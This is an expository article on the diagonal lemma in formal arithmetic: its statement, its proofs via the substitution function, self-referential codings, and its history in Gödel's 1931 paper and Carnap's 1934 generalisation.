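# The diagonal lemma: what it says, how it is proved, and who found it

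## What does the diagonal lemma say?

The diagonal lemma is a theorem about formal theories of arithmetic in which each sentence is assigned a code number. It states that for any property of numbers that the theory's language can describe, there is a sentence such that the theory proves that the sentence holds if and only if its own code number has the property. Kurt Gödel constructed one such sentence in 1931, and Rudolf Carnap generalised the construction in 1934. Logicians use the lemma to prove the main theorems about what formal theories cannot prove or define: Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, Rosser's strengthening of the first, Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and Löb's theorem on when a theory can prove that a given sentence is true if it is provable.

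### Theories, numerals and code numbers

The symbols of the language of arithmetic are 0, S (for "the successor of", the next number), +, ×, =, the usual logical signs, variables and parentheses. A formula may have free variables, which work like blanks. For instance, ∃y(x = S(SS0 × y)) has x free and means "x is twice something, plus one". It is true of exactly the odd numbers, so we will abbreviate it as Odd(x). A formula with no free variables is a sentence, and it is either true or false once the symbols have their ordinary meanings over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

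A theory is a set of axioms in some language. A theory T proves a sentence, in symbols T ⊢ D, when a finite chain of steps leads from the axioms to D by the rules of logic. T refutes D when it proves the negation of D, and T is consistent when it never does both. From here on T is always a consistent theory whose axioms a machine could recognise and which contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The usual measure of "modest" is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has seven axioms:

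- Sx ≠ 0
- Sx = Sy → x = y
- x ≠ 0 → ∃y(x = Sy)
- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

Q is too weak to prove some simple general statements, even when it proves every instance of them. For example, it proves 0 ≠ S0, S0 ≠ SS0 and so on, but not ∀z(z ≠ Sz), "nothing is its own successor". Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, shows this by adding a single object, Augustus Caesar, to the natural numbers and making him his own successor. With suitable sums and products for Caesar, all the axioms of Q still hold, but the general statement is false. Peano arithmetic, which also has the principle of induction, proves it easily. Q can still calculate, since it proves every true equation between particular numbers, and this is nearly all that the diagonal lemma needs.

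To state facts about particular numbers, the language needs names for them. The numeral for n, written n̄, is a 0 with n copies of S in front, so SS0 is the numeral for 2.

A Gödel numbering assigns a number to every string of symbols by a mechanical rule, and another mechanical rule recovers the string from the number. Heck reads the symbols as digits in base 16, with "(" as 1, ")" as 2, "¬" as 8, "0" as 11 and "=" as 15. The sentence 0=0 becomes the digits 11, 15, 11, so its Gödel number is 11 × 256 + 15 × 16 + 11 = 3067. Other rules work equally well for most purposes. The rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* assigns 1 to "0" and 5 to "=", then uses these numbers as exponents of successive primes, so 0=0 gets 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

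A code is a number, while a numeral is an expression of the language, a difference of type that *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) makes explicit. The usual notation blurs this difference a little by using ⌜D⌝ for both. ⌜D⌝ is the Gödel number of D, but inside a formula, which can contain only symbols, it abbreviates the numeral for that number. With Heck's coding, Odd(⌜0=0⌝) is therefore the formula Odd(x) with x replaced by 3067 copies of S followed by a 0.

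### Expressing and representing a property

A formula expresses a property if, given what its symbols mean, it is true of exactly the numbers that have the property. It represents the property in T if the axioms of T suffice to prove the formula for the numeral of every number that has the property, and to refute it for the numeral of every number that lacks it.

Odd(x) does both, even in Q. For 3, Q proves SSS0 = S(SS0 × S0), which supplies the required y. For 4, Q starts from the supposition that 4 is 2y + 1 and works downwards in steps of two until every case contradicts an axiom. But consider the longer formula

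Odd(x) ∧ ∀z(z ≠ Sz).

The added clause is true, so the whole formula is still true of exactly the odd numbers and therefore still expresses oddness. But it does not represent oddness in Q. To prove the formula of 3, Q would have to prove ∀z(z ≠ Sz), which is false in the model where Caesar is his own successor. In Peano arithmetic the same formula does represent oddness. The device comes from Smith's *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, where he calls the extra clause a "free-riding" truth. A more important example is the property of being the code of a sentence that T proves. Some formula expresses this property, but Smith shows by a short argument from the diagonal lemma that no formula represents it in T.

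Representing a function requires slightly more, since T must also prove that the value is unique. A formula F(x, y) represents a function f in T if, whenever f(m) = n, T proves ∀y(F(m̄, y) ↔ y = n̄). Every computable function has a formula that represents it in Q, a result that Heck credits to Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson (1953). The diagonal lemma relies on one such function, which computes the code of the formula obtained by substituting a numeral for a variable.

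Terms for representing vary in the older literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists "numeralwise express", "bi-numerate" and "define" among the terms that authors use. Smith prefers "capture", and warns that different authors have used "expresses" for both notions.

### The lemma in its two forms

Let T contain Robinson arithmetic. Then for every formula A(x) with x as its only free variable there is a sentence D such that

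T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

This is the syntactic form, and it is what logicians now mean by the diagonal lemma. The sentence D is a fixed point of A(x), and there is a mechanical procedure for constructing it from A(x). A theory counts as containing Q if one can translate the language of Q into the theory's language so that the axioms of Q become theorems, so a set theory with no symbol for addition can also qualify.

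With a coding like Heck's, no sentence D can be identical to A(⌜D⌝) if x occurs free in A(x). A sentence of L symbols has a code of at least 16 to the power L − 1, and the numeral for so large a number is longer than the sentence, so the sentence cannot contain it. The two sides of the lemma's equivalence are therefore different sentences that T proves equivalent.

The semantic form mentions no theory at all. For every formula A(x) of the language of arithmetic with x as its only free variable, there is a sentence D such that

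D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) is true.

Smith calls the semantic form the "Diagonal Equivalence" and reserves the word "lemma" for the syntactic form. If everything T proves is true, the semantic form follows from the syntactic one, because the equivalence that T proves is then true. Q meets this condition because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and logical deduction preserves truth.

An equivalence of the form D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) can be true without being provable in Q. Let A(x) be x = x, and let D be ∀z(z ≠ Sz). Both D and A(⌜D⌝) are true, so the equivalence is true. Q proves A(⌜D⌝), which is an identity, so if Q also proved the equivalence, it would prove D, and it does not. This is consistent with the lemma, which requires only that Q prove the equivalence for some sentence, and for this A the sentence 0=0 is an example. Much of the question of who discovered the lemma depends on the difference between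 truth and provability, since an author can establish that the equivalence is true without showing that any theory proves it.

The condition that T proves only truths matters too. Adding the false axiom ∃z(z = Sz) to Q gives a consistent theory, as the Caesar example again shows. This theory proves ∃z(z = Sz) ↔ ⌜∃z(z = Sz)⌝ = ⌜∃z(z = Sz)⌝ because it proves both sides. But the equivalence is false, since its left side is false and its right side is true.

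### Fixed points and self-reference

Textbooks often paraphrase the lemma by saying that D "says of itself" that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this suggests too much. The sign ↔ requires only that its two sides agree in truth value, and sentences can agree in truth value for reasons unrelated to what they are about.

Take Odd(x) once more, with Heck's coding. T proves 0=0. The Gödel number of 0=0 is 3067, which is odd, and T proves that as well. Since T proves both sides, it proves

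0=0 ↔ Odd(⌜0=0⌝),

and 0=0 is a fixed point of "x is odd". Yet 0=0 is a statement about zero. It contains no reference to 3067 or to oddness. Any other provable sentence with an odd code would do as well, and so would any refutable sentence with an even one. For example, ¬(0=0) has the digits 8, 1, 11, 15, 11, 2, which make an even number, and T refutes both sides of the corresponding equivalence. So one formula can have a fixed point that T proves and another that T refutes.

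The outcome also depends on the coding. In the prime-power scheme every code is even, so the fixed points of "x is odd" are exactly the sentences that T refutes. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) discuss the parallel case of "x is even" in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* and see little hope of any stable result about sentences that state their own evenness.

Picollo's *Reference in Arithmetic* rejects what it calls the "naïve view", that a sentence refers to itself whenever it is a provable fixed point of some formula. It uses Hannes Leitgeb's observation that every sentence B is logically equivalent to ⌜B⌝ = ⌜B⌝ ∧ B, which has the form A(⌜B⌝), where A(x) is the formula x = x ∧ B. On the naïve view, every sentence of arithmetic would therefore refer to itself.

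The gloss does fit the particular D that the proof of the lemma supplies. The proof builds D as a claim about the result of a certain substitution, and anyone who carries out that substitution gets D back, as *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* explains. Grabmayr and colleagues state a criterion that makes this more exact, naming it after Georg Kreisel and Leon Henkin. A sentence ascribes the property A to itself if it has the form A(t), where t is a term without variables and T proves t = ⌜A(t)⌝. The equivalence of A(t) with A(⌜A(t)⌝) then follows by exchanging equals for equals. The sentence 0=0 fails the test for oddness, since it does not have the form Odd(t). (The basic language of arithmetic has no term for the substitution function, so there D has to pick out its own code by a description.)

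Even this criterion may be too lenient. Grabmayr and colleagues take a formula for provability and a term that denotes a certain number m, then alter the coding so that the sentence "m is provable" receives the number m. The sentence passes the test, but only because they chose the coding to make it pass. It is also refutable, whereas the usual construction, applied to the same formula under the same coding, yields a provable sentence. Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, also examine how the behaviour of supposedly self-referential sentences varies with the coding, the formula and how the fixed point is obtained.

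Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not depend on whether the Gödel sentence is self-referential. As the note *Accidental and other fixpoints* observes, the proof uses only the fact that the sentence is a fixed point.

### The names

The lemma is also called the "self-referential lemma", a name that comes from the gloss and has the same drawbacks. "Fixed point lemma" is more exact. In mathematics, a fixed point of a function f is an x for which f(x) = x. The function here takes each sentence D to the sentence A(⌜D⌝), and D is a fixed point if T proves that D is equivalent to A(⌜D⌝).

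"Diagonal" refers to Georg Cantor's argument that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the listed sequences are written one below another, changing every digit on the diagonal gives a new sequence that differs from the nth one at its nth place, so it is not on the list. In the diagonal lemma, the rows are the formulas with one free variable, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, the columns are the numbers, and the nth entry on the diagonal is the sentence φₙ(n̄). Some formula of the language is true of exactly those numbers n for which the code of φₙ(n̄) has the property A. Unlike Cantor's new sequence, this formula is itself one of the rows. The sentence where its row crosses the diagonal is true exactly when its own code has the property A. Neither "diagonal lemma" nor "fixed point" occurs in Gödel's paper of 1931; later writers applied both terms to his construction.

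## How is the lemma proved?

The proof depends on one operation, which replaces a formula's free variable with the numeral for that formula's own code.

### The substitution function

The function sub does this kind of replacement on Gödel numbers. If m is the Gödel number of a formula with one free variable, then sub(m, n) is the Gödel number of the formula obtained by replacing that variable with the numeral for n. For example, if m is the Gödel number of Odd(x), then sub(m, 3) is the Gödel number of Odd(SSS0). If m is not the Gödel number of such a formula, sub(m, n) is defined to be 0, so that the function always has a value.

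A machine can compute sub. It decodes m into a string of symbols, checks that the string is a formula with one free variable, writes n copies of S and a 0 wherever that variable is free, and encodes the result. No step involves an open-ended search. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) accordingly classes the operation as primitive recursive, which means that a program can compute it using only loops whose length it fixes in advance. That is more than the proof needs, because Q represents every computable function (and no others, as Open Logic Project's *Representability in Q* adds). So there is a formula Sub(x, y, z) such that, whenever sub(m, n) = p,

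T ⊢ ∀z(Sub(m̄, n̄, z) ↔ z = p̄).

Nothing prevents m and n from being the same number. The value sub(m, m) is the code of what results when a formula receives the numeral for its own code, and this is the only case that the proof uses. (Raymond Smullyan later found ways to avoid substitution.)

### The short proof

Suppose first that T's language has a function symbol for sub, and that T proves every true equation of the form sub(m̄, n̄) = p̄. Given a formula A(x), let B(x) be A(sub(x, x)), let k be the Gödel number of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k̄), which is A(sub(k̄, k̄)).

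By definition, sub(k, k) is the code of the sentence that results from putting k̄ into the formula with code k. That formula is B(x), so the sentence is B(k̄), which is D. T can carry out this calculation, so

T ⊢ sub(k̄, k̄) = ⌜D⌝.

Equal terms can replace each other, so T proves A(sub(k̄, k̄)) ↔ A(⌜D⌝). The left side is D itself, so T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), as required. *Elements of Librationism* (2014) presents the argument in this form, following Craig Smoryński's 1977 account.

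Suppose, for example, that B(x) has code 31 and D has code 2047 (real codes would be far larger), and let ordinary digits stand for numerals. Then D is A(sub(31, 31)). To compute sub(31, 31), we substitute 31 for x in the formula with code 31, which is A(sub(x, x)), and take the code of the result. The result is A(sub(31, 31)), which is D, so its code is 2047. T therefore proves sub(31, 31) = 2047, and so it also proves D ↔ A(2047).

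The construction is not circular. D contains the numeral for 31, the code of B(x), rather than the numeral for 2047, D's own code. We know 31 before we write D, and we calculate 2047 from the finished sentence.

### The standard proof

The basic language of arithmetic has no term for sub, because its terms are polynomials and the values of sub grow exponentially. With Heck's coding, each additional symbol in a numeral multiplies the code by 16. But the language has the formula Sub, so we can rewrite "the value of sub(x, x) has the property A" as "there is a y that has the property A and is the value of sub(x, x)". The following proof is essentially the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma*.

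1. Let B(x) be ∃y(A(y) ∧ Sub(x, x, y)), where y is a variable that does not occur in A(x).
2. Let k be the Gödel number of B(x), and let D be B(k̄). So D is ∃y(A(y) ∧ Sub(k̄, k̄, y)).
3. The value of sub(k, k) is the code of D. This follows from the definition of sub, exactly as before.
4. T ⊢ ∀y(Sub(k̄, k̄, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝), because Sub represents sub in T.
5. T ⊢ D ↔ ∃y(A(y) ∧ y = ⌜D⌝), because line 4 allows T to replace Sub(k̄, k̄, y) in D with y = ⌜D⌝.
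6. T ⊢ ∃y(A(y) ∧ y = ⌜D⌝) ↔ A(⌜D⌝), by logic alone: something equal to ⌜D⌝ has the property just in case ⌜D⌝ does.
7. T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), from lines 5 and 6.

In line 4, T must prove that the value of sub is unique. If T proved only that ⌜D⌝ is a value, that is, Sub(k̄, k̄, ⌜D⌝), we could derive D from A(⌜D⌝) but not the converse. D gives only some y such that A(y) and Sub(k̄, k̄, y), so to derive A(⌜D⌝), T must prove that this y is ⌜D⌝.

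Without uniqueness this direction can fail. Suppose we replace Sub(x, y, z) with the formula Sub(x, y, z) ∨ z = Sz. Q still proves each correct numerical instance and refutes each incorrect one, because it refutes n̄ = Sn̄ for every n. Now let A(x) be x = Sx. The construction then produces a sentence D equivalent to ∃y(y = Sy), which Q cannot refute, as the Caesar example shows. But A(⌜D⌝) is ⌜D⌝ = S⌜D⌝, which Q refutes, so Q does not prove D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). The equivalence is still true, since both sides are false in the natural numbers. For the semantic form of the lemma, it is enough that the formula expresses sub.

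LibreTexts' *The Self Reference Lemma* secures uniqueness by adding a clause to the representing formula. The new formula means "z is a value and no smaller number is". Suppose p is the correct value and some z satisfies the new formula. Q proves that z is less than p̄, equal to it or greater than it. If z is less than p̄, Q proves that z is one of the numbers 0 to p − 1, and Q refutes the formula for each of them. If z is greater than p̄, then p is a smaller value, which contradicts the new clause. So z equals p̄.

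The proof does not need induction as an axiom of T, and Open Logic Project's *Fixed Point Lemma* points out that it already works in Q. It also does not assume that what T proves is true. Since Q proves the equivalence, so does every theory that contains Q, including the one with the false axiom ∃z(z = Sz). *Infinitary provability logic* (2026) mentions that a version of the lemma holds even in R, a theory weaker than Q with an infinite list of axioms, most of them about particular numbers. Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Diagonalization*, a computer-checked proof, assumes only that self-substitution is representable and that the theory includes intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than classical logic because it does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

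### The strong form

The short proof establishes more than the lemma. Write t for the term sub(k̄, k̄). Then D is A(t), and the equation that T proves is

T ⊢ t = ⌜A(t)⌝.

This is the strong diagonal lemma, which says that for every A(x) there is a term t without variables for which T proves this equation. In the numerical example, t is sub(31, 31), which denotes 2047 and occurs in the sentence whose code is 2047. In *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic*, Heck traces what seems to be the strong lemma's first appearance to a 1973 paper by Robert Jeroslow.

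Whether the strong form holds depends on the terms in T's language, and very little on how much T can prove. Heck compares ordinary Peano arithmetic with a version that has a function symbol for every primitive recursive function. The two have the same proof-theoretic strength, but only the version with the extra symbols has the strong form. The standard set theory ZFC is much stronger than either, yet it lacks the strong form in its usual language, whose only terms are variables. The strong form fails in the basic language of arithmetic because, under the usual codings, a term built from 0, S, + and × has a code at least as large as the number it denotes. The sentence A(t) has a larger code than t, so t cannot denote the code of A(t).

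Usually the difference does not matter, because T can exchange D for A(⌜D⌝) whenever it needs to. Heck found a case where it does matter. Add to arithmetic a predicate True(x) with two principles, for all sentences C and all terms t without variables:

- True(⌜¬C⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜C⌝)
- True(⌜True(t)⌝) ↔ True(t)

If the strong form holds, there is a term t equal to ⌜¬True(t)⌝. Then True(t) is equivalent to True(⌜¬True(t)⌝), which is equivalent to ¬True(⌜True(t)⌝) by the principle for negation, and so to ¬True(t) by the other principle. This is a contradiction. Heck proves that the same two principles are consistent with Peano arithmetic in the basic language with a usual coding. The ordinary lemma still supplies a D that is provably equivalent to ¬True(⌜D⌝), but the argument no longer yields a contradiction, because neither principle guarantees that when True applies to one of two equivalent sentences,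 it also applies to the other.

### Sentences that contain the numeral of their own code

Some codings remove the size obstacle. In a self-referential coding, for every formula A(x) there is a number n such that the sentence A(n̄) has the code n. The lemma then needs hardly any proof. If D is A(n̄), then A(⌜D⌝) is the same sentence as D, so D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) is just D ↔ D, which is a truth of logic.

Such a coding is not hard to construct. Start from an ordinary coding and go through the formulas with one free variable in order. For each A(x), choose an odd number n that is larger than every number already chosen and the length of every sentence already given a new code, and give A(n̄) the code n. Each new sentence is longer than the previous ones, so no sentence comes up twice. Every other expression gets the even number that is double its original code. A machine can still compute the code of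 any expression and recover the expression from its code.

In *Self-reference Upfront* (2020), Grabmayr and Visser trace the idea to a 1975 footnote by Saul Kripke. Many logicians regard these codings as contrived because they are not monotonic, meaning that an expression can have a smaller code than one of its parts. This is unavoidable with the usual numerals. The numeral for n contains the n shorter numerals for 0 to n − 1, so in a monotonic coding its code is at least n. A sentence containing that numeral would then have a code larger than n, so n could not be the sentence's own code.

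But the argument relies on how long the usual numerals are. Grabmayr and Visser also consider "efficient" numerals, which build up a number by doubling. The efficient numeral for 2²⁰ − 1 has 141 symbols, while the usual one has over a million. With these numerals they construct a monotonic coding that is self-referential. They reserve 16 for the first formula on a list, 32 for the next, then 64 and so on, and substitute the efficient numeral for each reserved number into its formula. The numeral is so short that all the parts of the resulting sentence can have codes smaller than the reserved number. Grabmayr and Visser conclude that either reasonable codings must meet stricter conditions than logicians have usually assumed, or the basic language can after all contain sentences that refer to themselves by name.

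Grabmayr (2018), in *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings*, proves the lemma for ordinary codings by using a self-referential one, in which every formula F(x) has some number n that is the code of F(n̄). A machine can translate between the two codings, so some formula Tr(x, y) represents the translation from self-referential codes to ordinary ones. Given a formula A(x), let B(x) be ∃y(A(y) ∧ Tr(x, y)), and let n be the self-referential code of B(n̄). Then T proves that the translation of n is the ordinary code of B(n̄), so B(n̄) is a fixed point of A(x). The proof needs no substitution function because the self-referential coding already guarantees that such an n exists.

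### Is the proof a trick?

Many logicians have found the standard proof easy to check but hard to understand. Vann McGee wrote of it in a 2002 MIT course handout, *Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem*, "It has a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone." György Serény's *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* quotes the remark, attributing it to "a respected logician." McGee tells his students that he will write down a sentence and verify that it works, but that he cannot give a satisfactory reason for choosing it, other than that Gödel did.

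Serény replies that the sentence is a translation of a paradox usually credited to Kurt Grelling. An adjective is heterological if it does not apply to itself. "Long" is heterological because it is a short word, and "German" is heterological because it is an English word. Is "heterological" heterological? If it is, it does not apply to itself, so it is not. If it is not, it applies to itself, so it is. The paradox needs only names of expressions and a way to apply an expression to its own name, and arithmetic has both. "This sentence is false" also needs the word "this", for which arithmetic has no counterpart.

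| Grelling's paradox | The diagonal lemma |
|---|---|
| an adjective, such as "long" | a formula F(x) |
| the adjective's name, in quotation marks | the numeral ⌜F⌝ |
| the adjective applied to its name: "long" is long | the sentence F(⌜F⌝) |
| this result is false | this result has the property A |
| "heterological" | the formula B(x) |
| "heterological" is heterological | the sentence B(⌜B⌝), which is D |

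The table accounts for B(x), the formula that McGee could not motivate. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, B satisfies

T ⊢ B(⌜F⌝) ↔ A(⌜F(⌜F⌝)⌝).

This is the definition of "heterological" with "has the property A" in place of "is false", and it is no more surprising. Taking F to be B gives the lemma. No contradiction follows as long as A is a formula of arithmetic. If some formula of arithmetic were true of exactly the codes of false sentences, using it as A would reproduce the paradox. So no such formula exists, which is Tarski's theorem.

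Serény's explanation of where the formula comes from seems right, though it will not satisfy anyone who finds Grelling's paradox just as mysterious. In *The Diagonal Lemma*, Heck suggests that arithmetic makes the proof look like "dark magic", and carries out the construction in English. Let the diagonalization of an expression be the result of replacing the nonsense word "blurg" in it with the expression's own quotation. Then consider the sentence: the diagonalization of "the diagonalization of blurg is weird" is weird. Making the replacement in the quoted expression produces this same sentence. On Heck's view, the lemma is a fact about expressions, which Gödel numbering then carries over to numbers.

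### Salehi's alternative proofs

Another response is to look for a different proof. In *On the Diagonal Lemma of Gödel and Carnap*, Salehi (2020) says that the literature since 1934 contains essentially one proof of the lemma, and gives new proofs of the semantic form and of a weak version of the syntactic form.

Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, derives the semantic form from Tarski's theorem. Suppose a formula A(x) had no semantic fixed point, meaning no sentence D for which D ↔ A(⌜D⌝) is true. Then D ↔ ¬A(⌜D⌝) would be true for every sentence D, so ¬A(x) would be true of exactly the codes of true sentences. Tarski's theorem rules this out, so A(x) has a semantic fixed point.

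This would be circular if the proof of Tarski's theorem used the diagonal lemma, as it does in most textbooks. Salehi therefore uses other proofs, including one based on Berry's paradox about "the least number not definable in fewer than" a given number of words. If arithmetic could define truth, it could also express "x is the least number that no formula shorter than v defines" with a formula of some length ℓ. Substituting 6ℓ for v produces a formula of roughly 5ℓ symbols. Only finitely many formulas are shorter than 6ℓ, so there is a least number that none of them defines. But the new formula defines that number and is itself shorter than 6ℓ, which is a contradiction. Salehi concedes that it is debatable whether the argument is free of circularity.

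For provability, the same reasoning gives less. Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, starts from a syntactic version of Tarski's theorem, on which T is inconsistent with the set of all sentences D ↔ ¬A(⌜D⌝). A proof of a contradiction is finite, so it uses only finitely many of them, say those for D₁, …, Dₙ. T therefore proves that at least one of these fails, which amounts to

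T ⊢ (D₁ ↔ A(⌜D₁⌝)) ∨ … ∨ (Dₙ ↔ A(⌜Dₙ⌝)).

If T proves only truths, one of the listed equivalences is true, and the semantic form follows. The disjunction is also enough to prove Rosser's incompleteness theorem. If T were complete, meaning that it proved or refuted every sentence, it would prove one of the equivalences and so have an ordinary fixed point. Rosser's argument would derive a contradiction from that fixed point, so T is not complete. But T may prove the disjunction without proving any of the equivalences, so the weak form does not supply the sentence that Gödel's argument uses, one that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability.

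Salehi shows in the same paper that the weak form is equivalent to suitably general versions of Gödel's first theorem, Tarski's theorem and Rosser's theorem, over a very small base theory without multiplication. To show that the equivalence is not trivial, he describes a setting in which all four fail. The language has addition but no multiplication, so a machine can decide which sentences are true. A computable coding can therefore give even codes to the true sentences and odd codes to the false ones. Under this coding, "x is odd" has no fixed point, because every sentence is true exactly when its code is even.

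Salehi also specifies the sentences in the disjunction, adapting an argument of Gregory Chaitin's. They are the statements "the complexity of i is greater than c" for i from 0 to c + 1, where the complexity of a number is the position on a list of the first program that outputs it. Programs 0 to c have at most c + 1 outputs between them, so at least one of the c + 2 statements is true. If none of these statements were a fixed point of A(x), ¬A(x) would test whether each one is true. Program c could use this test to find and output the first number with complexity greater than c, but then that number would have complexity at most c. However, program c has to use its own position on the list, and Salehi obtains such a program from Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, whose proof uses much the same technique as that of the diagonal lemma.

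Salehi also proves the full syntactic form. For any A(x), he finds numbers m and n such that Q proves the sentence "the formula with code m defines the number n" to be a fixed point of A(x). The proof begins with a formula that represents the function sub(x, x), and Salehi describes the proof as closer to the classical one than to his earlier one.

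## What did Gödel prove in 1931, and what did Carnap add in 1934?

In 1931 Gödel constructed a fixed point for one property, unprovability. Carnap pointed out in 1934 that the same construction works for any property the language can express. In the passages later logicians cite for the lemma, neither stated that the theory itself proves the equivalence.

### Gödel's informal construction

Gödel gave the construction twice in the same paper. The opening section of Gödel's *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) sketches it for *Principia Mathematica*, the system of logic and mathematics by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Gödel arranges the formulas with one free number variable in a list, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, and considers the property that n has when the system does not prove φₙ(n̄). Some formula of the system expresses this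 property. It has one free variable, so it is on the list, say as φₖ(x). For every n, then, φₖ(n̄) is true if and only if the system does not prove φₙ(n̄). Taking n to be k gives:

φₖ(k̄) is true if and only if the system does not prove φₖ(k̄).

Suppose everything the system proves is true. If it proved φₖ(k̄), that sentence would be true, so the system would not prove it. If it proved the negation, φₖ(k̄) would be false, so the system would also prove φₖ(k̄) and be inconsistent. The system therefore neither proves nor refutes φₖ(k̄).

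Gödel adds in a footnote that the sentence is not circular. It states that a certain substitution into the kth formula yields an unprovable formula, and that formula turns out only afterwards, "in some way by accident", to be the sentence itself.

### The official construction

The sketch assumes that all theorems are true. In his second section, Gödel replaces this with a weaker assumption that does not mention truth. His proof there applies to a system P, which combines Peano's axioms with the logic of *Principia*, and to any extension of P by a mechanically recognisable set of axioms. P alone is enough to show the method.

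Let noproof(m, n) be the relation that holds when m is not the code of a proof of the formula with code sub(n, n). (Gödel calls this relation Q, but here Q stands for Robinson arithmetic.) Gödel's Proposition V, whose proof he only outlines, is that P represents every primitive recursive relation. Since noproof is primitive recursive, there is a formula NoProof(x, y) that represents it.

1. Let p be the code of ∀x NoProof(x, y), in which y is free.
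2. Let G be ∀x NoProof(x, p̄), the result of putting the numeral for p back into that formula.
3. The value of sub(p, p) is the code of G, so noproof(m, p) holds exactly when m is not the code of a proof of G.
4. If m is the code of a proof of G, then P ⊢ ¬NoProof(m̄, p̄). If it is not, then P ⊢ NoProof(m̄, p̄).

Suppose P proved G, and let m be the code of the proof. By line 4, P would prove ¬NoProof(m̄, p̄). But G is the statement that NoProof(x, p̄) holds for every x, so P would also prove NoProof(m̄, p̄). Hence, if P is consistent, it does not prove G.

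It follows that no number is the code of a proof of G, so by line 4 P proves NoProof(0, p̄), NoProof(S0, p̄) and so on. If P also proved ¬G, it would prove that some number is an exception while proving of each particular number that it is not. Gödel calls a theory ω-consistent if this happens for no formula. So if P is ω-consistent, it does not refute G either. Consistency alone is not enough for this second result in general. Gödel's example of a theory that is consistent but not ω-consistent is P with ¬G as an extra axiom.

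### Does Gödel display the equivalence?

Prf(x, y) is a formula that represents "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y", and Prov(y) is short for ∃x Prf(x, y). A modern textbook would state that P ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). This line is not in either of the two sections that contain the construction.

Gödel's notation makes this easy to miss, because he writes about code numbers rather than formulas. He writes the undecidable sentence as "17 Gen r", which denotes a number. 17 is the code of the variable x, r is the code of NoProof(x, p̄), and Gen is the function that yields the code of a generalisation. His line (13) is an equation between numbers that amounts to sub(p, p) = ⌜G⌝. Gödel asserts this equation himself and does not say that P proves it. His lines (15) and (16), which correspond to line 4 above, are about what P proves, but only for one number m at a time.

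For every m, P proves both NoProof(m̄, p̄) and ¬Prf(m̄, ⌜G⌝). But P might still fail to prove that the two generalisations are equivalent, because a theory can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement, as Q does with ∀z(z ≠ Sz). P does prove the equivalence if NoProof(x, y) is the formula ¬Prf(x, sub(y, y)), with a term for sub whose values P can calculate. Then P proves sub(p̄, p̄) = ⌜G⌝, and substituting equals gives the equivalence. With this choice, G is the sentence that the short modern proof builds when A(y) is ∀x ¬Prf(x, y), "y is not provable". But Gödel's own argument needs only line 4.

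The choice of p and the calculation of sub(p, p) don't depend on unprovability, so any other formula A(y) could replace ∀x ¬Prf(x, y).

### Carnap's generalisation

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, made this substitution in *Logische Syntax der Sprache* (1934), translated into English as *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1937). One aim of the book is to show that a language can describe its own syntax without contradiction. Its main example, Language II, contains classical mathematics, and Gödel's coding allows the language to describe its own expressions using arithmetic.

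Section 35 states that for every syntactical property there is a sentence that attributes the property to itself, "whether rightly or wrongly". A syntactical property is one that depends only on the kinds and order of symbols, such as being provable in Language II. Carnap's construction translates directly into the notation used so far:

| Carnap | Present notation |
|---|---|
| str(x) | the code of the numeral for x |
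| subst[x, 3, str(x)], where 3 is the number of the variable | sub(x, x) |
| S₁, a formula for the chosen property | A(x) |
| S₂, which is S₁ with the substitution term in place of x | B(x), which is A(sub(x, x)) |
| b, the code of S₂ | k |
| S₃, the sentence with code subst[b, 3, str(b)] | D, which is A(sub(k̄, k̄)) |

This is the sentence D used in the short modern proof. That proof then shows that T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), whereas Carnap concludes that S₃, "syntactically interpreted", means that S₃ has the chosen property.

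Carnap's examples illustrate "rightly or wrongly". One property he mentions is being descriptive, which means containing non-logical vocabulary. The method produces a sentence that attributes this property to itself wrongly, because the sentence is purely arithmetical. He also describes a sentence that refers to itself as a printed object. It occupies nine numbered positions on a sheet of paper and states that the expression at those positions is descriptive. This sentence is true, because its phrase for "the expression at those positions" is descriptive.

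In section 36 Carnap applies the method to "not provable in II" and obtains a counterpart of Gödel's G, with a free variable where Gödel has "for all x". He first shows that II does not prove this sentence if II is consistent. If a number a coded a proof of it, the statement that a codes such a proof would be true. A finite calculation settles statements of this kind, which Carnap calls definite, and II proves the true ones. But by substituting a for the free variable in the sentence, II would also prove that a does not code such a proof.

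To show that II does not refute G, Carnap relies on a theorem that every sentence provable in II is analytic, whereas Gödel assumes ω-consistency. For a sentence of arithmetic, "analytic" means true under the intended interpretation. (Carnap had to cut the section containing this theorem from the German edition for lack of space.) If II refuted G, it would prove that G has a proof. That claim would then be true, but G has no proof. G is therefore analytic but unprovable.

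Carnap also outlines Gödel's second theorem, that II cannot prove its own consistency. He says that formalising the argument of the previous paragraphs yields a proof in II that if II is consistent, then G. Since II does not prove G, it does not prove that it is consistent. The formalised argument requires II to prove that the sentence described by the substitution term is G. The modern lemma isolates this fact about provability, but Carnap leaves it implicit.

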